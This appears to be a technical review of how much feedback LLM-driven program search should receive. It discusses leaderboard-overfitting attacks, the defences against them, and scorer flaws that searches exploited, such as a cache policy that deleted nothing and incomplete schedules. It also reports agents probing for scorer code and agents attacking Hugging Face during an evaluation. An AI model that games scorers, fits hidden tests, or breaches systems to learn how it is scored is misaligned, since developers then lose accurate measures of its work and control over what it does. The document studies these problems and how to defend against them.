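1. Fit a separate model to each feature, submit them one after another, and note which one caused the last improvement in the released score.
2. Keep that feature, submit models that combine it with each remaining feature, and again note which one caused the last improvement.
3. Continue in the same way, adding one feature per pass.

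In a simulation with 120 cases and 1,000 features, the researchers shuffled the outcomes so that no feature had any predictive value. About 40 of the cases counted towards the leaderboard. After ten passes, the mean squared error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on new data was still close to 1, the error of always predicting the average. The attack also worked on shuffled data from 628 people in an Alzheimer's study, where overfitting increased with every pass and was worse at more lenient significance levels.

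A program search that keeps each change that seems to help and builds on it follows much the same procedure as the attack, even if nobody intends to cheat. But the attack needed hundreds of submissions per pass, and the simulated leaderboard was tiny.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose a variant called LadderBoot, which adds noise to the released score. The scorer randomly samples cases from the leaderboard set with replacement, drawing as many as the set contains, and computes the score on this sample. It repeats this $b$ times and returns the average. It draws new samples for every submission, so the score fluctuates even without an improvement, and the attacker can no longer easily see which submission caused the last improvement. A smaller $b$ adds more noise. In the simulated example, $b = 10$ was enough to hide the last improvement, but 100 and 1,000 were not.

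On the shuffled Alzheimer's data, LadderBoot overfitted less than the Ladder in all nine combinations of $\alpha$ and $b$ tested. The researchers also estimated how many submissions an organiser could allow before the attack brought the leaderboard error more than 0.05 below the error on the final test set. The Ladder could allow fewer than 447 submissions at $\alpha = 0.5$ and fewer than 794 at $\alpha = 0.15$. LadderBoot with $b = 100$ stayed within this 0.05 limit at 1,785 submissions, the largest number in the experiment. The ordinary Ladder at $\alpha = 0.01$ did too, which suggests that a stricter threshold may work as well as noise. The researchers consider these numbers only a rough guide because the results depend on the data and the type of model.

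LadderBoot's noise is small compared with the recommended $3/\sqrt{n}$ based on Hardt's simulations. For a candidate that passes half of 1,000 tests, averaging ten resampled scores gives a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, about a nineteenth of that level. An attacker can also average out the noise by submitting the same model many times. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest rejecting repeated submissions. In a search loop, the scorer could instead store its noisy score and return it whenever a candidate produces the same outputs on the hidden tests. This also catches copies that differ only in a comment or a variable name.

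### Thresholdout

The Ladder compares each candidate with earlier ones, while Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, compares a candidate's results on two sets of data. In a program search, these would be the visible and hidden tests. If the two pass rates are close, the scorer returns only a single bit confirming that they agree, and the model can rely on the visible score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the scorer returns an estimate with calibrated random noise.

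For example, if the threshold is 5 points, a program that passes 90% of the visible tests and 87% of the hidden ones gets a confirmation. A lookup table that passes all the visible tests and almost none of the hidden ones gets a noisy estimate instead. The method can handle a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the number of hidden tests, as long as the number of times a candidate overfits grows no faster than the square of the number of hidden tests. Failed checks are therefore the main limit on the search, which can continue for a very long time if few candidates overfit.

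Dwork and colleagues also describe a related method, SparseValidate, in which the analyst may ask any yes-or-no question about the hidden data, such as whether a candidate passes at least 80% of the tests. Its guarantee depends on how many different sequences of answers are possible. If a search makes up to 500 such checks on 1,000 tests and stops after the fifth "no", the number of possible sequences is small enough to limit the gap to about 0.12.

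Both methods suit a search whose visible and hidden tests come from the same source. They would work badly on a benchmark such as *SpecBench*, where even programs that didn't game the visible tests often did much worse on the hidden ones than on the visible ones. The scorer would keep reporting overfitting and soon use up its allowance.

### What the guarantees assume

All these limits require hidden tests drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the program will have to handle. Hand-written unit tests are not such a sample. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 basic cases with 20 small variations each, they may be little more informative than 50 independent tests, and with $n = 50$ the limit for 500 one-bit messages is 1.9, which guarantees nothing.

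The score must also lie in a fixed range. A pass rate is always between 0 and 1, but a running time has to be capped and rescaled first. The counting argument covers only information that arrives through the counted messages, so it fails if the model saw the tests during training or if a candidate can send test data back in an error message. It also treats the score as a correct measure of the task, so it offers no protection against flaws in the scorer.

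When the assumptions do hold, the limits describe the worst case, and most searches probably stay far below them. For a score between 0 and 1, 100 hidden test cases and 90 evaluations, the limit is 0.57 even with one-bit feedback. Peng and colleagues' bin-packing searches were about that size and returned unrounded scores, yet nearly all of their gains held on new sequences. Blum and Hardt partly explain this. Someone who uses the test set only to check whether the latest attempt scores well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if they can see the exact score.

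### One-bit feedback for research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) applied the idea to language-model agents in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus, edited training scripts to develop machine-learning models for eight datasets, with tasks including image classification and language modeling. They had no access to the validation examples, and after each attempt the scorer reported only whether the new model improved on the best so far. They did about as well with this one bit of feedback as other agents did with full scores.

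The release rule has no step, so the smallest improvement counts. Instead, the researchers fixed a maximum of 50 attempts and 7 improvements in advance, and the search stops at whichever comes first. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so a history with seven improvements is determined by the positions of the other six among the remaining 49 attempts. There are

$$\binom{49}{6} \approx 14 \text{ million}$$

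possibilities, compared with about $10^{15}$ for 50 unrestricted bits. With 5,000 validation examples, this limits the gap to 4.7 percentage points at the seventh improvement and 2.4 points at the first. For classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues use a sharper inequality that can make these margins up to half as wide. The resulting intervals were narrow enough to show that the best models were really better than earlier ones.

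The cap on improvements would also stop an attacker who changes one answer at a time. About half of such changes raise the score, so the attacker would use up all seven improvements after about 13 submissions and learn only about a dozen answers. An honest search that makes many small improvements would also end after seven improvements. A designer could raise the cap, but this would widen the margin. With 1,000 tests and 500 rounds, a cap of 7 improvements limits the gap to 0.13, and a cap of 20 limits it to 0.21, the same as the Ladder with a step of 0.05.

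Bertran and colleagues also applied the counting argument to the output of the search. The first agent received full scores, and another model then summarised its best strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh agent had to rebuild the model from only this summary and the training data, so anything the first agent had learned about the validation set could reach the final model only through the summary. The formal limit is loose, at about 20 percentage points for 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 examples, because it counts every possible string of tokens, including meaningless ones.

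A 32-token summary was largely enough to reproduce the original performance. One strategy for training a language model, with about 30 non-standard choices, still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8. Agents were then given the validation data and told to maximise the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. These advantages disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary. As a test for overfitting, this loss of performance identified every checkpoint where the agent had exploited the validation data and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

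## Exploits that coarse feedback does not prevent

Coarse feedback limits what a search can learn about the hidden tests, so it doesn't prevent exploits that work whatever those tests are. For example, if the scorer for a sorting task checks only that the output is in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list passes every possible test.

### Test-specific and scorer-wide exploits

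A *test-specific exploit*, such as special-casing, depends on the contents of particular tests and fails on new ones. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over the software that surrounds a coding model. One variant scored a perfect 100 on the 30 tasks used in the search, compared with 46.7 for the original software, but none of its apparent security gain carried over to other tasks. Held-out tests easily reveal this kind of exploit.

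A *scorer-wide exploit* uses a flaw that affects every test, such as a constraint the scorer never checks. It works equally well on new tests, so the held-out gap is about zero. The guarantees for coarse feedback still hold, but they don't prevent the exploit.

The two kinds of exploit also need very different amounts of feedback. Learning the answers to 20 yes-or-no tests takes up to 20 bits. A scorer-wide exploit may take only one edit, which the generating model can make by accident. The aggregate score then jumps at once, so a single bit, "better than the best so far", is enough for the search to keep the edit. If such an edit turns up once in 1,000 candidates, the chance that a search includes it is 39% over 500 rounds and 78% over 1,500.

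### The cache policy that deleted nothing

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token. This key-value cache uses a lot of memory for long prompts, so engineers write eviction policies to choose which tokens' entries to delete. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. The scorer ran a language model with the reduced cache on RULER, a set of 13 long-prompt tasks, and averaged the results.

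Two searches produced policies that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, where a policy was supposed to delete 88% of the cache. The same model with its whole cache scored 95.7. The researchers found this suspicious and looked at which tokens the policies kept, and both had kept all of them. The generating model had dropped five characters from the last line of a function:

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # the k best tokens
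return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # every token
```

The `argpartition` function rearranges the token positions so that the *k* highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` selects them. Without the slice, the policy returns the whole list. The surrounding code didn't enforce the limit, and the scorer didn't check the length of the list, so a program that returned every position got the best score.

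The researchers made the scorer compare the number of returned positions with the limit and reject any mismatch as invalid output. They also restored the missing characters in the two policies, which then scored 68.2 and 27.0. The study's best honest policy scored 84.6.

A separate search of 1,500 rounds failed in a similar way. Its starting program had markers around the scoring formula, the only part the model was supposed to change, and the function that selects the tokens was outside them. But OpenEvolve's default prompt didn't mention the markers, and the software also applied edits outside them. By round 1,264 the model had rewritten the selection function without the same five characters, and the new program scored 95.6. It displaced a legitimate program from round 1,073 that had scored 90.7, close to the score of the best policy in the study.

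Hiding the test inputs would not have prevented either failure. According to the researchers, the prompt contained instructions, the parent program and a few other programs from the archive, but no test questions. The model didn't need them because the missing characters have the same effect on every question.

Rounding to the nearest 5 points wouldn't have helped either, since the honest program in the long search would still score 90 and the exploit 95. The Ladder with a 5-point step would also have released the exploit's score, because 95.6 is above the required 95. A 10-point step would have blocked the exploit, but only because the honest program had already reached 90. It would also have blocked any honest improvement on that program. If the exploit had come first, the Ladder would have accepted it.

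The length check catches both failures. The researchers also propose that OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, a change of about ten lines, and mention the markers in its prompt. That would have stopped the second failure, but not the first.

### Other conditions that scorers did not check

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) examined 600 program-search runs on five tasks. Three of the five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. The table shows how many runs ended with a best program that did this or misreported its result.

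| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering database transactions | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between cloud regions | no data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between cloud regions | a false price for the transfer | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
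| Heilbronn problem (placing points in a triangle) | nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The scorers for the last two tasks check the candidates' outputs.

The scorer rewarded schedules that finished quickly but did not check for missing transactions, so a schedule with only three transactions scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. No practical amount of rounding would hide a difference that large. The exploit appeared early, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it. Although it affected only three runs, it determined the main result for one search method, because researchers usually report the best of many runs. That method seemed to beat independent sampling, in which the model writes each program from the task description alone, by a factor of 5.06, but the factor was 1.02 without the exploit.

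Circle packing shows how much depends on the scorer. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, gave agents the familiar problem of placing 26 circles in a unit square, where the best known sums of radii are about 2.636. In some of their runs the highest recorded score was above $10^{10}$. Circles that don't overlap have a total area of at most 1, and for a given area the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so no valid packing can exceed

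$$\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88.$$

A one-line check against this number would reject the absurd scores, but not an exploit that produces a false score of 2.7. After these runs, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3.

In other runs, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini reviewed the candidates as a separate safeguard. It flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of the programs by the larger GPT-5.2-Codex in two configurations, and none of its own. There were only two runs per configuration, and it may have missed some of its own exploits, but it produced no absurd scores in the unreviewed runs either. The agents worked in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code, so they could have found the flaw by reading that code, without any feedback.

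Flaws in a scorer can be harder to check for when the scorer is a language model. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a search for prompts that make a chat model give unsafe replies, in which a classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be unsafe. The search also found, and then favoured, prompts that led the classifier to label harmless replies as unsafe. The developers replaced the classifier with a judge that compares replies, which was more resilient.

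A scorer can remove some flaws by doing the critical steps itself, which doesn't require keeping anything secret. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a search tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and candidates may change any part of the code. During evaluation, the scoring software overrides the candidate's choice of training data, validation data and validation text length. It also uses its own loss function, the formula that measures prediction error, because some programs had raised their scores by changing it.

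### Exploits that need no feedback

Coarse feedback also does not stop a generating model from using what it already knows. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a transaction scheduler that began with random ordering and arrived at the best published algorithm. The researchers think the model probably knew the algorithm from its training data. Using a known algorithm is legitimate if the goal is a good scheduler. But a model can also remember the answers to a public benchmark and put them in its first candidate, before the scorer has returned any feedback.

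New tests are a better defence against memorised answers than less feedback, but preventing the use of memorised methods requires changing the task. The researchers also tried a version of the scheduling problem for which they knew of no published solution. The search found an algorithm that cut total running time by 60% compared with the published one, and memory is a much less likely explanation for that result.

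Programs can also exploit regularities in the test data. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists small answer spaces, such as multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, as a common source of exploits. If 65% of the answers in a test set are "true", a program that always returns "true" scores 0.65. The model can guess from similar datasets that "true" is the more common answer. Anthropic's automated researchers exploited a similar regularity by relying on the most frequent answer to a mathematics problem.

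In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), models in training had to solve machine-learning tasks that came with a sample answer file showing the required format. On difficult tasks, smaller models submitted shuffled copies of the sample answers. This requires no knowledge of the tests and earns only a low score, but if a model can't solve the task, that score may still be higher than what a failed honest attempt would earn.

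A designer can measure how much such tricks raise a score before the search begins by scoring a few trivial programs, such as one that always gives the same answer and one that shuffles the sample. If the best of them scores 0.65, rescaling the score to $(s-0.65)/0.35$ gives that program zero. The same test would have exposed the flaw in the cache scorer, because a policy that deletes nothing is an obvious trivial program to try.

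### Looking for the missing information elsewhere

A capable agent that isn't told why its programs fail may search the file system or probe the scorer to find out. Withholding detail could then lead to a more serious breach than the leak it was meant to prevent.

There is little evidence that withholding information about a scorer causes agents to attack other systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a July 2026 evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This doesn't show that the lack of information caused the attack, because many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and the investigation didn't compare them with agents that knew how the scorer worked.

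Other evidence suggests that agents may also search their environment when they have plenty of feedback. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents can discover exploitable parts of the scoring set-up, such as a metadata file or benchmark script, while exploring normally during the task. One of Peng and colleagues' agents searched for the scorer's source code even though it received full error traces. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero.

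Coarse feedback might plausibly lead agents that can run commands to look for information outside the task, but this has not been settled. An experiment could test it by giving the same agents the same tasks, varying only the feedback, and counting their attempts to reach such information. A model that only returns text can act only through the candidates it writes, so isolating the process that runs them removes most of the danger.

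A designer can also explain the scoring rules without revealing any tests. Telling the model that a policy must return exactly *k* positions reveals nothing about the hidden questions and gives the model less reason to investigate the scorer. But a complete list of the scorer's checks also shows what the scorer doesn't check, so the designer should look for gaps in the list before sharing it.

### Full logs for developers

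Coarse feedback can also hide the scorer's faults from developers if they see only what the model sees. The cache researchers became suspicious because 95.6 was so close to 95.7. If they had recorded only "better" or "not better", they would have seen two successful searches and had no obvious reason to inspect the tokens.

The scorer can send the model one bit and still keep a full record for the developers, with exact scores, results on each test, error text and some measure of how much of the task the candidate completed. Oved and colleagues had logs of scores for all their runs, but for two of the tasks the logs didn't show whether a program had done the whole job, so they had to rerun programs to find out. They reran only those that would have become the best valid program so far, about six per run instead of 200. Seven of the broadcasting programs wouldn't run again, so nobody could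 check them. They conclude that storing one number per candidate, the share of the task completed, would have made all the reruns unnecessary.

That number has to come from the scorer's own measurements. In the broadcasting task, the scorer calculated the price from network data that the candidate submitted. Rerunning a program that altered this data produced the same false price, and only a comparison with the original data exposed the change.

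The model also must not be able to read the developers' records. Some of Ishibashi and colleagues' agents could query a database of all earlier attempts. Such a database is useful for a search, but it should not contain hidden test results. Developers can also leak information themselves, for example by reading about a failure on a hidden test and adding a hint to the prompt. Adding a general check to the scorer, such as the length check, reveals much less.

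After developers repair the scorer, the old exploits still have high scores in the archive, and the selection rule will keep choosing them as parents. The developers therefore have to rescore the archived programs, or remove them, before the search continues.

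## What coarse feedback costs the search

Suppose a program depends on ten independent yes-or-no choices, such as whether to sort the input first, and only one combination is right. If the generating model has no information about which one, the number of candidates it has to submit depends on what the scorer returns.

| What the scorer returns | Evaluations for 10 choices | Evaluations for 20 choices |
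|---|---|---|
| Which choices are right | 2 | 2 |
| How many choices are right | at most 11 | at most 21 |
| Better than the best so far, or not | at most 11 | at most 21 |
| All-or-nothing pass | about 512 on average | about 524,000 on average |

If the scorer returns a result for each choice, the model learns from the first candidate which choices to reverse, and its second candidate is right. If the scorer returns only a count, the model can use differencing. Scoring the first candidate and nine single changes reveals all ten choices, so the model finds the right combination by the eleventh candidate at the latest. If the scorer returns only pass or fail, each failure rules out just one of the 1,024 combinations, so the model has to try about half of them on average.

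The comparison with the best so far works as well here as the full count, but a release threshold can hinder the search much more. If the scorer reports an improvement only when a candidate gets at least two more choices right, a search that already has nine right will get no report of an improvement when it reaches the right combination.

The same arithmetic applies to someone extracting hidden answers. If the ten choices are the answers to ten hidden yes-or-no tests, every number in the table stays the same. A scorer that slows extraction will therefore tend to slow honest search too.

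Coarse feedback can slow the search for a good program less than the search for hidden test answers, because a model usually knows something about programming. If each of its first guesses has a 90% chance of being right and it tries the likeliest combinations first, it needs about 20 evaluations on average from an all-or-nothing scorer instead of 512. Knowing how to program doesn't help it guess arbitrary answers to hidden tests. Prior knowledge may partly explain why Bertran and colleagues' research agents did about as well with one bit per attempt as with full scores. Those agents could also train and examine models on their own data, so the scorer was not their only source of information.

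In real programs, unlike in the example, choices interact and a failed test can have several causes, so even per-test results don't show directly what to change. An answer key is much closer to the example, because each answer affects exactly one test. How much an honest search loses with coarse feedback should therefore be measured.

### Rounded and missing scores in prompt search

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang et al., 2023) introduced OPRO, a prompt optimiser that shows a language model earlier prompts with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, and asks for a better one. The researchers compared rounding the accuracies to whole percentages, grouping them into 20 buckets, and leaving them out. They reported that showing the accuracies helped the model judge the earlier prompts and write better ones.

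Even without scores, the model received the prompts in order of accuracy. The experiment therefore tested whether showing how much the prompts differ in accuracy helps when their order is already given. It did not test a search with no feedback.

Later systems have mostly returned more than scores. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much material a single evaluation produced in the largest experiment with each system. The estimates are about 2,000 tokens for OPRO, 8,000 for GEPA and 22,000 for AlphaEvolve, and up to 10 million for the paper's own system.

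### Recording what each edit changed

AdaEvolve, a recent program-search system, puts the parent's code into the prompt along with a few other programs, their overall scores, and the score changes of the parent's earlier offspring. The model has to compare the programs itself to find out which edit helped. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) adds a precomputed record of this comparison.

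After each evaluation, the software splits the parent and the new candidate into named functions and constants and lists the ones that differ. It stores this list with the change in every metric the scorer reports. A record might show that an edit to the retrieval function raised ranking quality by 0.02 and doubled the number of tokens used. The next prompts include the ten most recent records. When the search stalls, the prompt that asks for a new strategy includes records that compare each candidate with the seed program instead of its parent, to show the combined effect of a series of edits.

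The candidate programs retrieved documents for a query and used a language model to rank them. Their score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten. Lin and colleagues ran each search three times on each of the twelve datasets in BRIGHT, a retrieval benchmark, with a budget of 100 iterations. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, wrote the programs and did the ranking inside them.

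On held-out queries, the final programs averaged 0.346 with the records and 0.323 with plain AdaEvolve, while the seed program averaged 0.257. The records helped on nine of the twelve datasets. On ten datasets, the search with records reached AdaEvolve's final training score early, after a median of 31 iterations. Both searches had nearly stopped improving by the last quarter of the budget, so a few dozen more iterations would probably not have let AdaEvolve catch up. The search with less information seems to have levelled off at worse programs, whereas in the ten-choice example less information only delays the solution.

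The benefit depended on having several metrics. On circle packing, which has a single score, the search averaged 2.617 with the records and 2.619 without them. On a signal-processing task where removing more noise makes a filter respond more slowly, it averaged 0.698 with the records and 0.651 without. In an ablation on three of the BRIGHT datasets, showing the separate metrics raised the held-out score from 0.358 to 0.382, and linking them to the edits raised it to 0.403.

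More effective feedback also led the search to programs that did worse on what the score left out. When the score measured only ranking quality, the programs found with the records used 71,800 tokens per query, compared with 53,700 for AdaEvolve's. After Lin and colleagues added token use to the score, the programs found with the records used 11% fewer tokens than AdaEvolve's and still scored slightly higher on ranking quality, at 0.305 against 0.296.

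AdaEvolve already shows the model exact overall scores, so this experiment measures how much additional detail helps and provides little evidence about the harm done by rounding. The additional detail is fairly safe because the records contain no queries or relevance labels. However, they show exactly how each small edit changed the metrics, which is the information needed for differencing. That would be a concern for a scorer with 20 yes-or-no tests, but much less so for an average over many ranked lists.

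### Scores, summaries and full traces

Lee and colleagues went much further and let the generating model read nearly everything. They searched for harnesses, the programs around a language model that control what it stores, looks up and receives in its prompt. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the harnesses. It could browse a folder with every earlier candidate's source code, scores and execution traces, which include the prompts, the model's outputs and the changes to its memory.

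In the ablation, the harness had to help GPT-OSS-120B classify texts from three datasets, which covered criminal charges, diseases and chemical reactions. The model received labelled examples one at a time and then labelled new cases. The main search ran for 20 iterations and produced 40 candidates. The table gives the candidates' accuracy on the search set, the cases used to score them during the search. The first row comes from a separate comparison in the same paper, which used the same agent but made each candidate an independent attempt.

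| What the agent received | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback from earlier attempts | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the traces were the most important part of the feedback, and that summaries may even have hurt by leaving out useful details. With full traces, the median candidate beat the best candidate from every other row.

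The first row makes the middle two harder to interpret. The best independent attempt beat the best candidate from the search with scores, so the scores seem not to have helped the agent. A single accuracy figure may give the agent too little information about a program of several hundred lines. Or the best result may vary by several points from one search to the next, in which case the order of the first three rows means nothing. Either way, the ablation doesn't support the idea that adding a little detail always helps a little.

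A log from another of their searches shows an agent using traces to diagnose a drop in scores. The agent was trying to improve a harness for TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line tasks. The starting harness scored 64.4%, and the first two candidates scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Each contained a different bug fix, but both also had new instructions telling the model to clean up after itself. The agent concluded that these instructions made the model delete files it still needed. It restored the old instructions, kept the fixes, and got 63.3%.

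Three more changes to the control logic or the instructions also lowered the score. In the seventh iteration, the agent left both unchanged and added a short description of the software installed on the computer to the first prompt, which gave the best result of the run. If the agent had seen only the scores, the first two failures would have looked like evidence against two reasonable bug fixes.

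Full traces usually expose the questions too, since the prompts contain them. A designer can keep this method's diagnostics and still hide the material that decides the final score. *HERO* (2026) adapts Meta-Harness this way for a comparison on other benchmarks. The candidate harnesses may use read-only diagnostic tools but may not access the evaluation examples or reference labels during the search.

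### Written feedback in GEPA

*GEPA* argues that language models learn faster from text than from a number, because text can explain why an attempt failed. The paper compares its method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each answer a numerical reward and adjusts the model's weights accordingly. It uses both methods to improve systems built on Qwen3 8B for six tasks, including question answering, instruction following and mathematics. It measures the budget in rollouts, each of which is one scored run of the system on one question.

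| Method | Rollouts per task | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | none | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 24,000 | 48.9 |
| GEPA | 1,839 to 7,051 | 54.9 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six tasks, but on the 2025 AIME it scored 32% to GRPO's 38%. GEPA spent most of its rollouts scoring prompts for selection, and these rollouts produced no text for the model to read. It needed only 79 to 737 rollouts on the training questions, which supplied text, to reach its best result.

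GEPA is efficient by these numbers, but they can't separate the effect of the text feedback from that of other differences between GEPA and GRPO. GRPO changes a model's weights in many small steps, whereas GEPA rewrites a prompt, and a single new sentence can change the system's behaviour on every question. GEPA also uses a reflecting model, which adds its own knowledge of the task, and chooses parents in an unusual way. The cleanest test would be to run GEPA without the text feedback and keep everything else the same.

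Comparing GEPA with other prompt optimisers at least removes the difference between changing prompts and changing weights. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA raised the average score on the same six tasks by 12.2 points. MIPROv2, which uses a statistical model of past scores, raised it by 5.6 points. TextGrad uses written feedback, as GEPA does, but raised it by 6.1 points, so written feedback alone does not explain GEPA's lead.

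### Choosing parents by per-test results

GEPA's way of choosing parents resembles an older idea from genetic programming, the field that evolved programs by random mutation and recombination long before language models. Most methods there picked parents by an aggregate score. Lee Spector proposed lexicase selection in 2012, which uses per-test results:

1. Put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the programs that do best on the first test.
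3. Among those, keep the ones that do best on the next test, and continue until one program is left or the tests run out.
4. If several programs are left, pick one at random. Use a new order of tests for the next parent.

Suppose program A passes tests 1, 2 and 3, program B passes tests 1 and 2, and program C passes only test 4. A rule that always takes the highest total picks A every time, so the search may lose the only code that can handle test 4. Lexicase selection picks C whenever test 4 comes first, a quarter of the time, and A otherwise. It never picks B, because A passes everything B passes and test 3 as well. A later version treats nearly equal results as ties, which makes the method usable for continuous errors.

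GEPA finds the best prompts for each validation question and removes any prompt that another one beats or matches on every question. It then picks a parent at random from the remaining prompts, weighting each by the number of questions on which it is among the best. In the example, A has a three-quarters chance of being picked and C has a one-quarter chance, the same as under lexicase selection.

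The GEPA researchers tested this rule on four of their tasks with Qwen3 8B, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. With per-question selection, the average test score rose by 12.4 points over the unoptimised system. The gain was 6.1 points when the search always took the best prompt as the parent, and 5.1 points when it kept a pool of the four best. Always taking the best prompt usually brought a quick improvement, after which the search used up its budget on variations of that prompt.

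MIPROv2's gain on the same four tasks, with the same model, works out to 6.3 points. So GEPA had no visible advantage over a score-based method until it also selected parents by per-question results. The comparison is limited because it covers only four tasks and MIPROv2 also benefits from putting solved examples into its prompts. But the result suggests that much of GEPA's efficiency comes from detail that only the selection rule needs.

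A designer can therefore keep per-test results out of the prompt and still benefit from them in selection. But a selection rule that keeps programs specialized for individual hidden tests will also keep a program that special-cases one of them.

### What practitioners advise

In the ten-choice example, giving partial credit instead of a simple pass or fail, as Google Cloud recommends, reduces the search from about 512 evaluations to 11. This advice is sound for any task where partly correct programs lead to correct ones. It applies less well where a program can pass most tests by a shortcut that doesn't lead to a correct program, such as returning 0.

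*Let the Barbarians In* similarly recommends smooth scores, based on ten problems from computer-systems research. It also suggests giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero so that the search can still use their good parts. In one search, a program hit the 600-second time limit. The software had the model repair it, and the repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. An all-or-nothing scorer with no repair step would have discarded the original program.

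The researchers also describe noise in a network simulation, where randomly varying start times could give the same program different scores. GEPA accepts a new candidate only if it first beats its parent on a small sample, and on this problem it rejected 89% to 97% of the proposals. The researchers recommend taking the median of several evaluations. Their noise was accidental, but noise that a designer adds to protect hidden tests can have the same effect, and averaging it away would weaken the protection.

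The study does not simply recommend more detailed feedback. The researchers compared three levels of detail on a scheduling problem, in which a program decides when to run a job on cheap cloud machines that may become unavailable at any moment and when to pay full price to meet a deadline.

| Feedback to the model | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Overall cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
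| A detailed breakdown for every scenario | 10.2% |

They conclude that guidance helps but that too much detail can lead to overfitting. That is plausible, but the final results alone can't establish it, because a long breakdown might also distract the model from the few scenarios that matter. Scores on the scenarios used in the search would help distinguish these explanations. If the model overfitted, the detailed feedback should have improved results on those scenarios and worsened them on new ones, whereas a distracted model would do worse on both.

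The differences are also not very large for this problem. In the study's main experiments on the same task, the standard deviation across three runs ranged from about 0.5% to 5% of the cost, depending on the system and the model. The 2.8-point gap between moderate and detailed feedback could therefore easily be chance. The 5.3-point gap between moderate feedback and the overall cost is more convincing.

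The study also credits per-scenario feedback for GEPA's success on four problems with many separate results. GEPA had the best average on all four with GPT-5 as the generating model, but with Gemini 3 it was clearly best on only one and tied on another. GEPA also selects parents differently from the two systems it was compared with, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of feedback.

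### How much of the gain is overfitting

Most of these comparisons measure the value of feedback by the final program's score. More detailed feedback about the tests can raise that score by helping the search write better programs or by helping it fit the tests more closely. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in ImpossibleBench, models cheated less but also solved fewer tasks honestly.

Lin and colleagues report training and held-out scores for the component-aware records, so readers can see how much of each search's improvement carried over to the held-out queries.

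| Search | Gain over the seed, training queries | Gain over the seed, held-out queries | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 0.119 | 0.066 | 55% |
| With component-aware records | 0.149 | 0.089 | 60% |

Both searches lost at least 40% of their apparent improvement on new queries. The records added 0.030 to the training score but 0.023 to the held-out score, so their benefit was about a quarter smaller on held-out queries. Judging by training scores alone would therefore have overestimated the value of the extra detail, but not by much. Part of the loss would have occurred with any kind of feedback, because both searches picked their final programs by exact training scores.

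The ablation on three datasets suggests that different kinds of detail can have opposite effects. Showing the separate metrics increased the drop from training to held-out queries from 0.058 to 0.066, and linking them to the edits reduced it to 0.051. With three runs per dataset, these differences are too small to rely on. They would make sense if feedback on which edits helped lets the model drop the ones that did nothing.

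The Meta-Harness ablation needs more caution because its accuracies come from the search set. The best result there was 56.7% with traces and 41.3% with scores only, a difference of 15.4 points. The harness Lee and colleagues selected from the search with traces scored 48.6% on the test set. Some of the drop from 56.7% may be overfitting, and some may come from harder test cases. If the best scores-only harness had also scored 41.3% on the test set, the difference would have been 7.3 points. Overfitting could therefore account for about half of the measured advantage at most, unless the scores-only harness would have done better on the test cases than on the search cases.

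Two other results suggest that most of the remaining improvement is real. The selected harness beat the best hand-designed one by 7.7 points on the test set. On nine datasets that the search had never used, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the hand-designed harness. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026), a later study of Meta-Harness, also runs the original and the optimised harness on a shared test set.

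Lee and colleagues used the same 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks for the search and the final result, so nobody can calculate a held-out gap. They did this because the benchmark is small and splitting it would have weakened the feedback. To look for special-casing, they read the harnesses and searched them for text specific to individual tasks. This can catch a copied answer, but it will miss a general-looking rule that happens to suit these 89 tasks. The final harness scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the best starting harness, a difference of one or two tasks.

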